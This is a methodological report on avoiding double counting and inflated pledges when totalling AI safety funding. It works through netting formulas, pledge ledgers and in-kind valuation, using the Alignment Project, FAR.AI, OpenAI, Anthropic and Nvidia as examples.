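Foundations, governments and companies often pay one another, so adding their figures together can count the same money several times. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a regranting fund, the fund passes it to a university group, and the group spends it on salaries. All three can truthfully report $1 million for AI safety. Adding the reports gives $3 million, although the group spent only $1 million on research.

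### Subtracting the transfers

The correction is to add up everything that the bodies in the tally paid out, then subtract every payment that one of them made to another:

net total = sum of all reported outlays − sum of transfers between bodies in the tally.

An outlay here is any payment, whether a grant to another organization or a researcher's salary. In the invented example below, each row shows what one organization paid out in a year, in millions of dollars, and each column shows who received it.

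| Payer | To the fund | To the lab | To the university | To staff and suppliers | Total outlay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Foundation | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Company | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Fund | – | 3 | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| Lab | 0 | – | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| University | 0 | 0 | – | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 9 | 23 | 54 |

The five bodies report $54 million in outlays. They paid $31 million of that to one another (14 + 8 + 9), so the net total is $23 million, less than half the gross total. The net total matches the column for staff and suppliers, which shows the money that left the group. The foundation and the company together put in $25 million, of which $2 million is still in the fund's bank account.

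An analyst should subtract a transfer only if both the payer and the recipient are in the tally. If the tally leaves out the lab and the university, the other three bodies report $37 million, and the only transfers between them are the $14 million paid to the fund. The net total is again $23 million. Also subtracting the fund's $11 million in grants to the lab and the university would give $12 million, which is too low because this tally counts that money only once.

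The formula can also go wrong when the payer and the recipient record the same money in different years. Suppose a foundation reports a $9 million commitment to a fund in the first year, and the fund receives and pays out $3 million in each of three years. Always subtracting the foundation's figure gives a net total of $3 million a year, while always subtracting the fund's figure gives $9 million in the first year and nothing afterward. Both methods give $9 million over the three years, but subtracting the fund's figure in the first year and the foundation's in the other two gives $15 million.

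### The Alignment Project and its backers

For a real fund, the hard part is finding out who paid what. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 backers of the fund, including public bodies, technology companies, philanthropies and venture investors. The British government put the fund at over £27 million in February 2026, but only three of the contributions have a published amount.

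| Backer | Joined | Published amount |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6m ($7.5m) |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | July 2025 | up to C$1m |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | July 2025 | up to £5m in computing credits |
| AISI, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency | July 2025 | – |
| Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | – |
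| Microsoft, Australian AI Safety Institute, AISTOF, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | – |

The fund started with over £15 million, and AISI announced another £12 million when the second group of backers joined. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million leaves about £6.4 million from the other five newcomers and any increases by the original backers.

It is unclear whether the totals include the computing credits. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the credits as one of three kinds of support from a project backed by over £15 million, but Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, describes them as an addition to the £15 million.

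OpenAI announced its gift in dollars and the British government announced it in pounds, so a search for identical amounts wouldn't catch the duplicate. A tally that included both figures would show about $15 million.

Dollar conversions of the whole fund also vary. GovConExec's *OpenAI, Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project to Strengthen Safe AI Development* gives over $36.3 million, while Business Today gives $34 million. Business Today's total implies a rate of $1.26 to the pound, which would make OpenAI's £5.6 million about $7.1 million, but the same article gives $7.5 million, which implies a rate of about $1.34. Subtracting $7.5 million from $34 million would understate the other backers' contributions by about $2 million at the higher rate.

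Renaissance Philanthropy could also be a source of double counting, because it backs the fund and helps administer OpenAI's grant. If it included the $7.5 million in a figure for money under its management, an analyst could easily mistake the money for a separate contribution.

### Following Canada's contribution

Canada's contribution can appear in even more places, from a national budget to a university's accounts. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Government of Canada, 2024) reports an initial budget of C$50 million over five years for the institute. Part of this money goes to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs a research programme for the institute. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) puts the federal contribution to that programme at C$27 million.

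In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the institute would contribute C$1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR. The same release gives the project's launch total as C$29 million, or £15.9 million. At that exchange rate, C$1 million is about £550,000.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four research projects, two led from the University of Toronto and two from the University of Alberta, that each receive C$165,000 for one year. Each university could therefore record C$330,000 in grants from money that the federal government, CIFAR and the Alignment Project have already reported.

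| Where the money appears | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Federal budget for the institute | C$50m |
| Federal contribution to CIFAR's programme | C$27m |
| Contribution to the Alignment Project | C$1m |
| First-year grants to four projects | C$0.66m |
| Sum of the four figures | C$78.66m |

Each of these figures is part of the one above it, so the total is C$50 million, not C$78.66 million. Adding the Alignment Project's £27 million would count the C$1 million again.

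The project's website lists the Canadian institute and CIFAR as separate backers, so an analyst might also count the same C$1 million twice, once for each. The UK government's February 2026 release lists only CIFAR.

The four grants use C$660,000 of the C$1 million. CIFAR may extend them for a second year, and the remaining C$340,000 would pay for two extensions at the same rate. Extending all four would bring the total cost to C$1.32 million. A count based on university grants will therefore differ from one based on the government's announcement, even though neither contains an error.

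CIFAR's yearly total needs checking for the same overlap. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. That figure probably excludes the four alignment projects, because CIFAR announced them in February 2026, raising its number of projects from 12 to 16. But it could include them if CIFAR counted the C$1 million as awarded when the government announced it in July 2025.

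Canada's money may never pass through Britain. CIFAR funds the four projects under its own programme, and Davidson's 2025 article describes the contribution as specifically for Canadian research. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute's guide for applicants, distinguishes projects that the institute funds directly from others in the scheme. The £27 million therefore seems to include some grants that backers pay directly rather than through a shared fund.

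A tally should include either the Alignment Project or its backers' contributions to it, but not both. Counting the project is more practical, because OpenAI's and Canada's contributions make up only about £6.2 million of the £27 million. The analyst would then subtract those two contributions from the funders' own totals.

The same adjustment isn't possible for the British government, because AISI hasn't published its share of the fund. Adding the fund to AISI's £240 million allocation double-counts any of that allocation that AISI puts into the fund. The overlap could be anything from nothing to nearly £21 million.

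### The same grants in a performer's accounts

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents grants from the recipient's side. It names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and the AI Safety Fund as principal supporters. Grant records show that nearly all of the money came from one donor, although the title suggests a broad group.

In September 2025, Coefficient gave FAR.AI $28,675,000 over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which reproduces the funder's description of the grant. Longterm Wiki also lists $919,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which brings the sum to $29.6 million. If FAR.AI's total is only slightly above $30 million, less than $500,000 is left for the other three supporters and Coefficient's earlier grant in April.

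Nearly all of FAR.AI's total therefore also appears in its funders' records. Some of it may be counted a third time in a company's reported giving, because companies help finance the AI Safety Fund, which gave FAR.AI a grant.

Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to FAR.AI is a matching pledge of $719,000. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that the donor behind a grant round matches outside donations at a set rate, up to the pledged amount. If the rate were one dollar for each dollar donated, FAR.AI would need $719,000 from others to receive the full match. The match and the outside donations are different money, so a tally should include both once they arrive, but it shouldn't also add a FAR.AI fundraising total that already includes them.

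FAR.AI has distributed money to others as well as doing its own research. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* lists $12 million that Coefficient gave FAR.AI in June 2024 for its own grantmaking. If an analyst adds up the income of research groups, any of that money that FAR.AI passes to another group will be counted twice. Counting only what each group spends on its own research avoids this.

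### Money that an adviser directs

The netting formula removes payments between bodies, but an adviser can help direct a grant without receiving the money. Suppose Longview recommends a $5 million grant and the donor pays it straight to a laboratory. The donor reports $5 million given and Longview reports $5 million directed. The gross total is $10 million, and there is no payment between the two to subtract. The analyst has to count the grant only once, under the donor, or under Longview if the donor isn't in the tally.

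Longview's figure of over $60 million for 2025 is hard to correct for double counting because Longview both advises donors and runs its own funds. Grants from those funds count as Longview's spending, but grants that donors pay directly do not. An analyst would need a list that separates the two kinds of grant and names the donors.

Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, so a tally that lists the fund and Tallinn's personal giving separately would count the same grants twice.

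In one round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another programme, Lightspeed Grants, had recommended money that the fund or a related organisation had already paid out as early grants. The fund explains in a footnote that its total for recommended funding attributes this money to Lightspeed, while its total for distributed funding attributes it to the organisation that paid. Each total includes the money once, so someone who added the two totals would count it twice.

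Grants from joint programmes can also be counted twice. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites proposals for about $10 million in grants, in collaboration with Macroscopic. If both organisations reported the full amount as their own giving, a tally across funders would show about $20 million.

### Investment in safety companies

Money invested in a safety company can be counted again when the company spends it. The Alignment Project offers grants to universities and non-profits but may offer venture capital to for-profit companies. Its investors could report this investment as support for AI safety, and the company could later report the same money as research spending.

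Suppose investors put $20 million into a new company that builds tools for testing AI models. In its first year, the company spends $6 million on research and $2 million on sales, and keeps the remaining $12 million. Adding the investment to the research spending gives $26 million. The netting formula gives

$20 million + $8 million − $20 million = $8 million.

The analyst then removes the $2 million for sales, which leaves $6 million of research. The other $12 million may pay for research later, but the company could also spend it on advertising.

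An investor who buys shares from an early employee pays the employee rather than the company, so the purchase adds nothing to the research budget. Press reports sometimes combine such purchases with new investment in one figure.

Sales can lead to double counting too. If an AI company pays $3 million for testing tools, it may count the purchase as safety spending. The toolmaker may then spend the $3 million on research and report it too. The formula treats this like any other transfer, but an analyst has to know who the customers are, and companies often keep that confidential.

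### How much repetition the funder bulletin contains

According to Manifund's funder bulletin, money that appears in more than one row makes little difference to the overall picture. That is probably right for 2025. Four of the funders in its $566 million total mainly pass on or direct other people's money: Longview ($60 million), AISTOF ($15 million), Manifund ($6 million) and the Long-Term Future Fund ($1 million). If every dollar from those four also appeared in another row, removing the $82 million overlap would lower the total by 14 percent, to $484 million.

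That ceiling assumes the other four funders (Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences) did not report one another's money. Coefficient's row is so large that double counting among the smaller funders can't change the total much.

Published grants confirm a far smaller overlap. Both rows may include the $1.75 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund, which is 0.3 percent of the total. The bulletin also mentions Coefficient's donations to BlueDot as a possible repeat, but it lists no grants by BlueDot for 2025, so those donations can't inflate that year's total. Coefficient's $16 million grant to Longview dates from October 2024 and would cause an overlap only in a tally that covered both 2024 and 2025.

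The actual overlap is therefore probably between 0.3 and 14 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from Longview, and a list of its donors and the amounts they gave would remove much of it. The same list for AISTOF would remove most of the rest.

Double counting distorts the figures for individual funders more than the total. The $1.75 million from AISTOF is 29 percent of Manifund's $6 million, so a study of how much new money Manifund brought to the field could be badly wrong. For 2026, the bulletin's first edition lists $20 million from Lightcone Commons, a new fund whose first donors include Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient's main donor), and the Long-Term Future Fund. Much of that $20 million could already be counted in other rows, but the full amount is only about 1 percent of the year's expected giving.

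The bulletin avoids much larger overlaps by listing funders and leaving out most of the organisations they support. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million and the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) would raise its 2025 total to $632 million. At least $29.6 million of the extra $66 million would be counted twice, because it came from grants to FAR.AI by Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the bulletin already lists. It also lists Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, which back the Alignment Project, but the rest of the overlap cannot be calculated without knowing how much they contributed.

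## Pledges that are repeated, stretched or never paid

Subtracting transfers corrects for money that two organisations both report, but not for money that a funder announces twice or never pays, because there is no transfer to subtract. To catch those errors, an analyst has to check the wording of each pledge and then follow what the funder does.

### How to read a pledge

The simplest way to inflate a total is to count a repeated announcement as new money. In July 2025 OpenAI promised $50 million to non-profits, as Newsday reported. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, awarded $40.5 million of it in December. The remaining $9.5 million appears in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, along with another $50 million for 2026. That second $50 million appeared again in October 2026 in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026),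 which lists the 163 recipients. The five amounts add up to $200 million, twice what the Foundation promised. (The recipients are community groups, so none of it is safety research.)

Comparing the total a funder has promised just before and just after an announcement shows how much of the pledge is new. Wording such as "remaining" or "includes" often means that the new amount is smaller than the headline figure. For example, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a set of grants from August 2026 as following through on a commitment from April.

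Reports can also misstate the period a pledge covers. Nvidia's $250 million of computing power looks like a yearly sum if a tally leaves out the five years it covers. The OpenAI Foundation announced a plan to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, which became an annual commitment in Blockchain.News' headline, *OpenAI Foundation Commits $1B Annually to Healthcare AI and Safety Programs*. A reader could take that to mean $5 billion over five years. Writing the first and last dates from the funder's own page next to the amount avoids both errors. Checking that page also helps to catch plain mistakes, such as Digital Health Insights' report of the Foundation's first $50 million for non-profits as $50 billion.

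A pledge of "up to" an amount sets only a maximum, so the cautious figure to record is the least the funder could give without breaking its word. The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026) reports $1 million in research funding and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models for the 14 projects that OpenAI chose in August. The cautious figure is therefore $1 million, not $2 million. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 each in credits, which add nothing to the total until the company makes awards.

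Conditions work similarly. For example, $52 million of Resolution's grant is conditional on its hiring and its need for compute. How firm such a pledge is depends on what has to happen and who decides whether it has happened. If the funder decides, the conditional part is closer to an option than a promise.

Some pledges cover several purposes but give only one amount. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes this as subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, training and technical support for bodies such as water utilities and community banks. It isn't money for research, though it may well make the public safer from AI-driven attacks. A quick test is to cross out every purpose except safety research and see whether any stated amount is left.

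A pledge with no end date can stay unpaid forever without the funder breaking it. A reader can test for this by trying to name the date on which the funder would have broken the pledge. A pledge of shares may have no fixed value, so the reader needs to know whether it is for a number of shares or a dollar amount, and whether anyone has sold shares to pay for research yet.

### OpenAI's 20 percent of compute

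On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on this problem. The team was to be the main research effort, but OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute. Because the pledge was to the problem rather than to the team, compute that other teams used on the problem could count toward it.

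It was also unclear what the 20 percent was a share of, because "secured to date" could mean only the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or also include any chips it had contracted for that would arrive years later. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or very little until the fourth year.

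Suppose OpenAI's computing capacity in the first year was 100 units and its capacity then doubled every year. Both numbers are invented. The readings give very different amounts of compute for alignment:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
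| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The last row fits the wording only if OpenAI had already contracted for the later capacity in 2023. If the base is fixed at the 2023 level, the promised compute becomes a small share of OpenAI's total as the company grows quickly. In the fourth year, it would be 20 units out of 800, or 2.5 percent.

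OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the company had never kept the promise. They said that the team got far less than 20 percent in the regular quarterly allocations, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for more. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and had just resigned, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the anonymous sources said that the problem got worse after the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive in November 2023, while another said that it had been there from the start.

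OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on social media that they were grateful for his work and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. According to Kahn, their reply covered testing and security but gave no figure for compute.

This is good evidence that the team didn't get 20 percent of the 2023 capacity in its only year, but OpenAI may not have broken its promise under the other fixed-base readings. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI owed very little by May 2024 and could still give the rest to other teams. Still, a promise that a company can keep by doing almost nothing for three years is worth much less than the headline suggested, and most readers in 2023 surely expected more.

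The four years of OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge end in July 2027, and the company's 2026 figures on staff time don't show how much of the compute it has delivered. Gan cites the pledge as a forerunner of current policy proposals on compute shares, including one from the AI Futures Project to reserve a minimum share for transparent safety research. Such a minimum would be much easier to check if the policy specified the total compute, the period and the work that counts.

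A newer OpenAI promise also used an undefined term. In September 2026 Altman said outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The programme that followed in November has assessors from four organisations. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

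### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health research and AI resilience, its term for work that reduces the risks of AI. It did not divide the sum between the two purposes or give a schedule. In March 2026 OpenAI published a plan to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes. Part of this is early spending from the $25 billion, so adding the two figures would count some money twice. The plan also covers jobs and community programmes, which fall outside the $25 billion pledge.

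The most recent figures come from press reports. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the New York Times, states that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to early December 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* attributes these figures to the Foundation's new tax filing, which can't be right because the filing covers only 2025. The 2026 figures are therefore less well supported than the 2025 figure of about $41 million, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes from the filing.

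| Amount | Period | Purpose | Stage |
|---:|---|---|---|
| $7.6m | 2024 | Grants by OpenAI's non-profit | Grants in tax filing |
| About $41m | 2025 | Almost all for community groups | Grants in tax filing |
| $25bn | No end date | Health and AI resilience | Pledge |
| At least $1bn | Year from March 2026 | Four programmes | Pledge |
| $1bn | Eight months to December 2026 | All programmes | Commitment |
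| Several hundred million dollars | Eight months to December 2026 | All programmes | Disbursement |

If the reports are right, the Foundation reached its one-year goal of $1 billion in commitments about four months early. That is a sharp rise from 2024, when its grants came to $7.6 million, according to OpenAI's tax filing. Even if every dollar counts toward the $25 billion pledge, the total is only 4 percent of it. At $1 billion every eight months, the Foundation would need almost 17 years to commit the full amount. The pledge has no end date, so the Foundation isn't late, and it may well speed up.

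It is much harder to find out how much of this is for AI safety. By early June 2026, the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, according to *Resilience in the age of AI*, a post by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. He listed four areas of work: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He didn't say how much each would receive. At the start of October, the Foundation's home page still linked to his post as the latest news on AI resilience.

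Manifund's funder bulletin estimated that the Foundation would give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. It based this on the $1 billion plan and the $130 million in grants, which it treated as already made, although Zaremba had said they were not yet final. If the four areas shared the $130 million equally, model safety would get about $33 million, roughly an eighth of the bulletin's estimate. The equal split is only an illustration, and Zaremba promised more grants. The estimate could be about right for AI resilience as a whole, but it is probably too high for research on making AI models safe.

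The Foundation may also find it hard to turn its wealth into grants. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, but it had started that year with only about $14 million on hand. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that much of an earlier $130 billion valuation existed on paper rather than as cash for grants. The pledge is fixed in dollars, so if OpenAI's value fell, the Foundation would have to give up more of its stake to pay the same amount.

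### Anthropic's shares for public benefit

Anthropic has made a promise in shares instead of dollars. In 2026 it issued 846,840,960 shares to a public benefit subsidiary that it wholly owns, according to a Barron's article in Mint on the company's share prospectus. At the assumed listing price of $74, they were worth

846,840,960 × $74 ≈ $62.7 billion.

That is about 110 times the bulletin's total for all AI safety funders in 2025, so it would make up nearly all of any tally that included it. The tally would also change with the stock market. The holding is just under 5 percent of OpenAI. In November 2026, Інше ТВ's *ШІ-гіганта OpenAI оцінили у $1,25 трлн* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg, said potential investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from an earlier forecast of $1.5 trillion. Five percent would be $75 billion at the old forecast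 and $60 billion at the bottom of the new range. The $15 billion difference, which reflects no change in giving, is far more than all the foundations in the bulletin give to AI safety in a year.

Barron's does not mention any part of the holding being reserved for safety research. Public benefit can cover medicine, education or poverty as well as AI safety. Anyone who wants to count part of the holding would need to find a binding rule in the prospectus on how the subsidiary may use the shares. Without one, the entry for safety research is zero until the subsidiary makes a grant or pays for a project. The board can also add up to another 2 percent each time the share price rises by half, but it may never do so.

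In a debate about Anthropic's safety record that thezvi covered, chief executive Dario Amodei listed the share contribution among actions that had cost the company a lot. New shares do reduce existing shareholders' portion of the company, so the cost is real, but it doesn't show what the money will be for. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares eventually. Those pledges are non-binding, and Barron's gives no deadline or purpose for them.

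### Money that would have been spent anyway

A funder can pay a pledge in full without increasing the amount of safety research. Additionality is the part of a contribution that the funder would not have spent on safety anyway. Suppose a company that spends $40 million a year on safety research pledges $100 million over the next two years, and then spends $50 million in each. Anyone with access to its accounts can confirm that it paid. How much the pledge added depends on what the company would have spent without it:

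| Yearly spending without the pledge | Paid over two years | Additional |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $30m (the company was planning cuts) | $100m | $40m |
| $40m (no change) | $100m | $20m |
| $50m (growth was already planned) | $100m | $0 |

A bank statement can confirm the middle column, but no record can confirm the first, which is what the company would have spent without the pledge. The company's managers know most about that, but they also gain from giving a low figure. The best available evidence is usually a budget that the company approved before it thought of the pledge or, failing that, its spending trend in earlier years.

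Gan can measure extra safety compute exactly in an economic model, because the model assumes a reference path on which safety gets 5 percent. A real company has no such path for outsiders to look up, so its extra safety compute is harder to measure.

Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new Superalignment team, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). If the old team used 3 units of compute a year and the new one got 5, OpenAI could report 5 units for Superalignment, but the increase would be only 2. OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT, so Superalignment wasn't meant to replace that work, but the researchers who transferred from the old alignment team still didn't add to OpenAI's safety staff.

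Reorganisations can make past spending a misleading baseline. Fortune (2026) reported that the expenses of OpenAI's non-profit fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business. Almost everything the Foundation pays out now is new compared with the non-profit's giving in 2024, but some of it could replace research grants that the company would otherwise have made, such as its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. Analysts should therefore look at the Foundation's and the company's giving together, because if one rises by $10 million and the other falls by the same amount, recipients get no more than before.

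Additionality also depends on other funders. A foundation may give a laboratory $5 million that it would not otherwise have spent on safety, and another donor may then decide that the laboratory no longer needs the $5 million it had planned to give. The field still gains if that donor funds a different safety group, but not if it buys malaria nets, even though the first foundation did what it promised. It therefore makes sense to report payments as facts and additionality as a separate estimate, alongside the assumption about what would have happened without the payment.

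### A simple pledge ledger

A ledger for pledges needs little more than a spreadsheet. Each promise gets one entry, with its funder, purpose, deadline and a link to the funder's own announcement. A later announcement adds only the amount by which it raises the promise. The balance at the end of a period is

open pledges = previous balance + new pledges − payments − expired pledges.

In this invented example, a company pledges $30 million for safety research by the end of 2026, repeats the pledge at a summit, and then announces a $45 million programme that includes the original $30 million. The extra $15 million is due by the end of 2028.

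| Date | Event | Headline | New | Paid | Expired | Open |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2024 | Original pledge | 30 | 30 | – | – | 30 |
| December 2024 | Payments for the year | – | – | 8 | – | 22 |
| February 2025 | Same pledge repeated | 30 | 0 | – | – | 22 |
| December 2025 | Payments for the year | – | – | 10 | – | 12 |
| March 2026 | Enlarged programme | 45 | 15 | – | – | 27 |
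| December 2026 | Payments on original pledge | – | – | 6 | – | 21 |
| 31 December 2026 | Original deadline passes | – | – | – | 6 | 15 |
| Total | | 105 | 45 | 24 | 6 | 15 |

The headlines add up to $105 million, but the company promised $45 million and has paid $24 million. Of the remaining $21 million, $6 million has expired and $15 million can still be paid on time.

The other kinds of inflation need a few more rules. The ledger counts an "up to" pledge at its guaranteed minimum and lists a conditional amount in a separate column until someone confirms that the condition has been met. It records shares by number and adds no dollar value to the total until a sale or a grant. It counts a mixed pledge only at the amount stated for safety research, so the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion would start at zero and rise as the Foundation named grants for model safety. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge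 needs its own ledger in units of compute, and any part that OpenAI hasn't shown it delivered would expire in July 2027.

Pledges without a deadline need a default one. Five years is arbitrary but workable, and a funder that thinks it unfair can publish its own date. In a ledger that combined AI resilience and health pledges, any of the $25 billion still unpaid would then expire in 2030, so the Foundation would have to pay an average of $5 billion a year to fulfil the pledge in time. If a funder paid late, the ledger's keeper would count the payment in the year it arrived and subtract the same amount from the expired total.

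## Putting a value on donated computing power, staff time and access

Companies often support outside safety researchers with things they already have, such as chips, AI models and their engineers' time. They usually announce these in-kind contributions as dollar amounts, although nobody may ever pay that much for them. A ledger can show when a company delivers the computing power it promised, but not what it is worth.

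Giving in kind can cost a company much less than giving cash. If its chips would otherwise be idle, lending them to researchers costs little more than the electricity and technical support. The gift may also help the company's business, because researchers who learn to use its products may later buy or recommend them.

A gift that costs the company little can be worth a great deal to researchers. A university group may be unable to afford thousands of chips for months at a time. Researchers cannot buy some gifts at all, such as the chance to study a model before its release, which only its developer can give.

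### Four values for the same gift

Suppose a cloud company offers a safety laboratory 10 million chip-hours in one year, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The company's published price is $5 per chip-hour, but a research buyer could rent similar chips for $3. These prices and all the amounts in the table are invented.

| Value | How to calculate it | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| List price | 10 million × $5 | $50m |
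| Market price | 10 million × $3 | $30m |
| Giver's extra cost | 10 million × $0.80 for electricity and support | $8m |
| Value to the recipient | Smallest cash grant the laboratory would accept instead | $20m |

The list price is the easiest to find, but large customers usually negotiate a discount. The market price is what a research buyer would pay for the same kind of chip, with the same reliability and contract length. It is the best value for comparing the gift with cash, because a foundation would have to spend $30 million to buy the laboratory this much compute.

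The giver's extra cost is how much the gift raises the company's costs or lowers its income. The $8 million figure assumes that the chips would otherwise have been idle. If the company turned away customers who would have paid $3 per chip-hour, its extra cost would be the $30 million in lost revenue.

A donation can be worth more or less to the recipient than its market price. With $30 million in cash, this laboratory would buy less compute and hire more people, so it would accept a smaller sum in cash instead of the donated compute. But if no provider would rent it so many chips at short notice, the gift could be worth more than $30 million. Invoices don't show this value, so an analyst would have to ask the laboratory, which has a reason to overstate it to please its donor.

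A total that compares funders should therefore use the market price, and only for compute that researchers used on work that fits the tally's definition of AI safety research:

value = quantity used × unit price × fraction spent on eligible work.

If the laboratory uses 7 million of the 10 million chip-hours, all on safety research, the gift is worth

7 million × $3 × 100% = $21 million.

Starting from the headline figure gives the same result. A market price 40 percent below the $50 million list price is $30 million, and 70 percent of that is $21 million. Both percentages are invented, so an analyst shouldn't use them as standard discounts for real gifts. If a fifth of the compute went to making models faster rather than safer, the eligible fraction would be 80 percent and the value would fall to $16.8 million.

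### Nvidia's pledge to British researchers

Nvidia described its five-year pledge, announced on 14 October 2026, as a "compute donation valued at $250 million", or $50 million a year. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* distinguished computing resources from cash, while Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250M in UK for AI safety, security research* called the pledge an investment. The confusion may have started with Nvidia's press release, in which one British minister calls the pledge a donation and another calls it an investment. An investor normally receives a stake or a share of the profits, and the release mentions neither.

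EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) makes clear that researchers will receive computing capacity rather than grant payments. It also lists five British start-ups that Nvidia plans to invest in, in fields such as biology and quantum computing. Nvidia's release on the donation doesn't mention these start-ups, so a tally should leave the investments out.

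Nvidia doesn't explain how it arrived at $250 million. Its release doesn't give a unit price or the number of chips or chip-hours, and the company has yet to settle the providers, the technical design and the commercial terms. Nvidia also lists the contribution's value and timing among its forward-looking statements, which it does not guarantee. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the four values the $50 million a year represents. If it is a list price, the invented discount and usage rate above would reduce it to $21 million. If it is already a market price, only the usage rate applies, which gives $35 million.

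Better evidence should be available once the work begins. Nvidia plans to fund the compute through British cloud companies in its partner network, and their invoices would show what it paid. Nvidia's net cost could be lower than that amount, since these companies presumably buy its chips. If a partner charged $30 million and spent $10 million of it on additional chips that cost Nvidia $4 million to make, Nvidia would earn back $6 million, so the gift would cost it $24 million.

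An invoice is weaker evidence of the market price if the buyer partly owns the seller. Nvidia has a £500 million stake in the British data-centre company Nscale, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia To Invest £2 Billion In UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut*. Nvidia hasn't named the partners for the donation, and Nscale may not be one of them.

The release gives no start date for the five years and doesn't explain what happens if the price of compute changes. Suppose, for illustration, that rental prices fall by 20 percent a year. If Nvidia provides $50 million of compute at current prices every year, researchers will get about 2.4 times as many chip-hours in the fifth year as in the first. If it provides the same number of chip-hours every year instead, the five years are worth

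$50m + $40m + $32m + $25.6m + $20.5m ≈ $168 million.

It is also unclear whether all the compute will go to safety research. Nvidia reserves it for research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Most will go to the wider British safety and security research community, and the rest to two new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR, and to Imperial College London.

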